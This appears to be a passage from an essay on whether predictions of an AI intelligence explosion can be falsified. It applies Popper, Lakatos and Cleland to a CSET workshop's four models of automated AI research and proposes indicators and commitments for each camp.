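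If the deadline passes without such a system, Clark's Brier score on the question will be 0.36. A sceptic who had said 20 percent would score 0.04, and the evidence would favour the sceptic by 2 to 1. If the system arrives by the deadline, Clark will score 0.16 and the sceptic 0.64, and the evidence will favour Clark by 3 to 1. The system's arrival would not necessarily mean that an intelligence explosion was under way.

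Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has an earlier deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes it as imprecise and lacking intermediate steps to check. The post uses a description of powerful AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to restate the forecast in a form that could prove false, and argues that it probably will. Unless they agree on such a restatement beforehand, Anthropic and its critics could look at the same systems in spring 2027 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

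## Can evidence decide between rival views in advance?

Different assumptions, as well as vague wording, can lead people who study the same AI systems to opposite conclusions. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still worse than people in at least some important areas. Each group's assumptions could explain away evidence against its view, so Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance.

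The evidence for this is a day and a half of discussion, not a survey or an experiment. The discussion shows how knowledgeable people argue, but not whether they could agree on stricter rules.

### Four models of automated research

Participants often talked past one another because they had different models of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- Explosion. AI does a growing share of the research. It raises productivity by perhaps 20 percent at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Some tasks resist automation for a while, but faster progress soon overcomes them, and people end up with almost nothing to do.
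- Fizzle. AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too meagre for improvements to compound. Capabilities level off fairly early.
- Fixed bottlenecks. AI takes over some activities, such as coding and running experiments, but not others, such as devising whole research programmes. The activities left to people limit the pace of everything else.
- New human tasks. AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that it can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, and people remain central to it.

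Research can't keep accelerating on its own if the return to research is too low (a fizzle) or if better AI stops adding much to total research effort (a fixed bottleneck). The model with new human tasks fits neither camp neatly, because it combines rapid progress with a lasting role for people. The speed of progress alone therefore can't identify the right model, which also follows from Burtsev's reproduction number.

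Toner and colleagues give an example of how each camp can fit the same evidence to its own view. In 2025, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer, and predict that performance would jump once that software improved.

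The other example is a success for AI, the growing share of research tasks it can do. People who expect an explosion argue that each newly automated task helps to automate the next. Sceptics reply that the tasks automated so far are unusually easy to define and check, so rapid progress through them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner. Until a bottleneck appears, it is hard to know whether none exists or one exists but hasn't begun to matter. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic in autumn 2026, which is consistent with both possibilities.

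### Which assumption should take the blame?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it made the risky prediction that massive bodies bend light. If that prediction had failed in 1919, the failure would have counted against the whole theory. Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

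The claim that an intelligence explosion will happen some day fails Popper's test for a scientific claim because, with no deadline, it can never be refuted. The claim that one will never happen passes, but only an explosion could refute it, so nobody could learn in advance that it is false. Either side can make claims that are testable sooner by naming a quantity and a date, as *AI 2027* did.

Even a dated prediction rarely follows from a hypothesis alone. This is known as the Duhem–Quine point, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. If *H* is the hypothesis, *A₁* and *A₂* are auxiliary assumptions and *O* is the predicted outcome, the reasoning is:

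*if H, A₁ and A₂ are all true, then O will happen*

If *O* doesn't happen, at least one of *H*, *A₁* and *A₂* is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. For example, *H* might be that an intelligence explosion is coming, *A₁* that a certain test measures the abilities needed for research, *A₂* that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and *O* that AI passes the test. If AI fails the test, someone who believes *H* can keep believing it by rejecting *A₁* or *A₂*.

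Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction can be reasonable. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 40 percent chance and is 60 percent sure that a test measures the right abilities. If an explosion is coming and the test does measure them, AI is certain to pass. Otherwise it has a 50 percent chance of passing. If AI then fails, the probability of an explosion should fall from 40 to 21 percent, and confidence in the test from 60 to 47 percent. Had the same person been 95 percent sure of the test, the probability of an explosion should fall to 3 percent. A failed prediction is therefore stronger evidence against a hypothesis if people have checked the auxiliary assumptions first.

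Researchers could check the assumptions in both of the workshop's examples without waiting for an explosion. They could give the same AI model better software to see whether software was holding back computer use. To find out whether automated tasks are unusually easy to check, they could rate many tasks on ease of checking before AI attempts them, then see whether the ratings predict which ones it can do.

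### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos doubted that any single test could refute a major theory. One of Popper's favourite tests concerned Uranus, which had strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle found Neptune there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt hiding the planet.

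Le Verrier later tried to explain discrepancies in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers could check this prediction, just as they had checked the one that led to Neptune, but they never found the planet. Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the orbit without it in 1915.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls "a radical revision" of Popper's criterion. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters keep and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. It is progressive if these changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the event.

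Marxism provides an example of a bad repair. McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that Marx's theory implied socialist revolution would come first to the most advanced capitalist countries. When it came to Russia instead, some Marxists attributed this to Lenin's genius. This repair predicted nothing new and contradicted the theory's core claim that impersonal economic forces drive history.

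Those who expect an explosion also have a hard core, which is the belief that feedback from AI will outweigh the growing difficulty of research. When they blamed software for AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard, they also predicted rapid improvement. By the end of 2025, AI had beaten the median forecast on OSWorld, the test of computer use. That counts as a successful prediction, although the improvement may have come from better models and not from the software. Their record on dates is worse, since Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Postponing a date is only a repair unless the new date comes with a prediction that people can check sooner.

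The sceptics' core belief is that some part of research will hold back the rest. If they are right about easily checked tasks, AI should do much better on those tasks than on ordinary work. METR's 2025 review of AI-written code supports this, since even the code that passed automatic tests wasn't ready to use. But the sceptics who treated computer use as a lasting obstacle were wrong. If sceptics name a new obstacle whenever AI overcomes the previous one, without saying which will endure, their programme is degenerating.

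On this record, both programmes have made some progress, but only with auxiliary assumptions. AI can improve rapidly at using a computer and still do poorly on work that is hard to check, so these successes don't help us choose between the two hard cores.

### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper had a more general objection to forecasts of history. He argued that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who knew today what people would discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Since the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history either.

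This argument is much stronger against forecasts of what will be discovered than against forecasts of the rate of progress, so it may not rule out every singularity hypothesis based on machines making discoveries. Nobody in 1971 could have described the chips of 2014, yet anyone who expected the number of transistors to keep doubling would have been right. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, similarly sees no inherent problem in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, only in predicting what it will be.

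Rescher adds that a forecast becomes less secure as it becomes more detailed. We might be quite sure that a tree is 25 feet tall, give or take 5 feet, and completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards. Likewise, predicting that AI research will speed up is safer than predicting by how much, and describing the algorithm responsible is riskier still.

How fast research slows down depends partly on how many good ideas remain. Rescher points out that we can estimate how much oil is undiscovered because we know the size of the Earth, but we don't know how much knowledge there is to discover. A forecaster can measure how quickly ideas have been getting harder to find, but not how close the next useful idea is.

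Popper distinguished scientific laws from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses long in advance because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. AI research is none of these, since it depends on investors and chip factories, and each new method changes how researchers work.

Popper accepted conditional predictions. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes him as saying that people may test social theories by predicting developments "under certain conditions". An economist can therefore say that progress will accelerate if the elasticities multiply to more than 1. To turn this into a dated forecast, the economist must also show that the product will stay above 1, which is much harder.

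Even Popper needed the general expectation that knowledge would go on influencing history. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper's argument against some of its critics but finds in it a weak form of historicism, the kind of theory Popper was attacking.

The argument also counts against forecasts of a plateau. McDonough's example of a failed prophecy is Thomas Malthus's warning that population growth would soon cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have foreseen later advances in agriculture. Rescher quotes the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Robert Millikan, who thought it "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Both men predicted limits that new knowledge removed. Anyone who says AI will stall at a particular bottleneck is predicting that nobody will discover a way around it.

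Forecasts can also change what happens. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx and reform their practices to prevent a revolution. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If governments slowed the research and no intelligence explosion followed, believers and sceptics could still disagree about whether the warning had prevented one.

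### What could anyone know about the other side?

Vinge claimed that people would have to discard their models once a singularity arrived. If this means that nothing beyond a singularity can be known, someone who believes it can't consistently make any prediction about the aftermath, including that superintelligent machines will cure all diseases, kill everyone or make the economy double every month.

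Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Rescher expects some present knowledge to survive future science, including facts about the past, the speed of sound and the molecular structure of water. People can also predict some outcomes without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't foresee the moves but can be fairly sure of losing.

The beginner can make that prediction only by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. Claims about life after a singularity need a similar assumption about what the machines would want, and another about what they could do outside AI research. Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about the second point. Some thought it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would be good at many other things, while others expected it to need costly data and training in each new field.

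Researchers can start to test that disagreement now. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI systems learn new tasks from less data (their sample efficiency) as AI research becomes more automated. They also ask how far simulations and automated laboratories can replace slow experiments in which each result determines the next step. If AI still needs large amounts of data and many slow experiments in other fields, a singularity in AI research could take much longer to affect the rest of the world.

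### Traces of the past and causes of the future

Geologists and palaeontologists also judge hypotheses about events that happened only once. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that their methods are as sound as those of experimenters. These geologists and palaeontologists propose rival explanations, then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others.

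Before 1980, scientists had proposed disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid to explain the extinction of the dinosaurs. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found about 30 times the normal amount of iridium in rock from that time, which pointed to volcanoes or an asteroid. Researchers later found shocked quartz in the same layer. On Earth this kind of quartz occurs only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions, so most geologists accepted that an asteroid had hit. Many palaeontologists still weren't convinced that the impact had caused the extinctions. They wanted evidence that species had died out quickly and worldwide, and studies of fossil ammonites helped to provide it.

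This method works because most events leave far more traces than anyone needs to identify them. A few pieces of glass are enough to show that a window broke. Future events are harder to infer because the present usually contains only some of their causes. In Cleland's example, a short circuit burns down a house only if something flammable is nearby and there are no sprinklers. Similarly, an AI system that writes most of a company's code might be one cause of an intelligence explosion, but we can't tell from seeing it whether the other conditions are present.

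Part of the method still applies, because if an intelligence explosion has already begun, its early stages have left traces in company records. METR did something like historical science when it weighed rival explanations for Anthropic's faster progress. Such work can show what happened up to October 2026, but not whether the acceleration will continue.

Cleland's history of continental drift also shows why a mechanism matters. In 1912 Alfred Wegener could explain why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, but not what moved the continents. Magnetic stripes on the sea floor later provided a smoking gun, but drift was widely accepted only when plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. Accelerating curves of population and output are like Wegener's early evidence, since several mechanisms could produce them. Wegener was right that the continents had moved, so a missing mechanism is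 a reason to look for one rather than to dismiss the hypothesis.

Popper doubted that anyone could find a law by watching a single process. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says that observing one caterpillar won't help us predict that it will become a butterfly. But AI development includes many smaller processes that repeat, because successive models and competing companies go through similar stages. Researchers can look for regularities in these, as astronomers do among stars they can't experiment on, but future models may not follow the same pattern.

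Cleland also describes a case that complicates Popper's advice to fix the criteria beforehand. In 1976, the Viking landers tested soil on Mars for microbes. When a lander added radioactive nutrients, the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, and heating a sample stopped the reaction. Both results suggested life, but a second dose of nutrients failed to produce the expected new burst of gas. Nobody had anticipated this combination, and the landers couldn't run the further experiments needed to investigate it. Most scientists now reject the biological explanation, although two of the original investigators kept defending it. Rules for judging AI should therefore include plans for follow-up tests, because the first result may fit nobody's predictions.

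### Where the four models differ

Toner and colleagues suggest three kinds of indicator: broad AI abilities, benchmarks of particular research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. Benchmarks can give earlier warning, because AI can usually do a task before companies rely on it, but benchmarks don't reflect real working conditions. Information from companies reflects those conditions but tends to arrive later. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas and deciding strategy, the most advanced parts of AI research.

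The table applies the four models to indicators that follow from these suggestions. Some of the indicators would need new experiments.

| Observation | Explosion | Fizzle | Fixed bottlenecks | New human tasks | When the models separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on well-defined tasks | Rise | Rise, then level off | Rise | Rise | Late, if at all |
| Pace of progress with the same chips and staff | Keeps rising | May rise, then falls | Rises, then levels off | May keep rising | After several years |
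| Share of today's research tasks that AI can do | Approaches 100% | May approach 100% | Stops short | Approaches 100% | Late |
| Gain from each doubling of research effort | Large enough to compound | Too small to compound | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Possibly now, with company data |
| How researchers spend their time | Little left to do | Little left to do | More time on the same few activities | More time on new activities | Within a few years |
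| What people add to a team of AI agents | Less with each generation | Less with each generation | A lot, on the same tasks | A lot, on changing tasks | Possibly now, on small projects |

No single row distinguishes all four models reliably and early. Evidence about what people contribute can separate the two models in which they remain important from the two in which they don't. Evidence about the gain from more research effort can then help separate an explosion from a fizzle.

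How researchers spend their time may reveal a bottleneck before the pace of progress does. Suppose choosing what to study initially takes 20 percent of a research project's time. In one case, AI doubles the speed of all the other work every year but never speeds up this choice. In the other, AI speeds up everything equally, by a factor of 1.67 a year.

| Year | Pace with a bottleneck | Pace without one | Time spent choosing, with a bottleneck | Time spent choosing, without one |
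|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 67% | 20% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 80% | 20% |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart by their pace before the fourth year if the uncertainty were as large as in METR's estimate for Anthropic. Records of how researchers spend their time could show the difference by the second year. But they wouldn't show that the bottleneck was permanent, and believers in an explosion could still expect AI to remove it soon.

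### What each camp would have to commit to

That reply is useful only if the believers have said in advance how soon they mean. They could name the activities most likely to hold AI back and give a date by which AI will have taken them over. They should also agree not to count higher scores on well-defined tasks as support, since nearly all the models predict such gains.

Sceptics who expect fixed bottlenecks should name specific tasks that AI won't be able to do by a given date, and say who will judge the results. "Messy work" is too broad, because some messy task will always remain. If AI succeeds at those tasks, the sceptics should become less confident that bottlenecks will last, even if they can think of a new bottleneck. Those who expect a fizzle should say how large a gain from additional research effort would change their minds.

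The model with new human tasks is the hardest to test, because nobody can list tasks that don't exist yet. Its supporters could instead name in advance a result that would show people were no longer needed. For example, they might count it as evidence against their model if teams of AI agents alone did as well as teams of people and AI agents with the same computing power on research projects lasting several months.

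Stating probabilities beforehand makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction. Suppose a believer gives an explosion a 50 percent chance. The believer also gives AI a 90 percent chance of taking over a certain activity by the end of 2028 if an explosion is coming, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. If AI fails to do so, the believer's confidence in an explosion should fall from 50 percent to about 13 percent. If the believer decides afterwards that the 90 percent figure should have been 60, confidence would fall only to about 36 percent.

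Both camps would also need data that neither controls. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) describes public disclosure about AI development as minimal, and Toner and colleagues note that companies may choose what to disclose partly to attract investment. Companies would therefore have to agree to publish the relevant figures before knowing which camp's view the figures would support.
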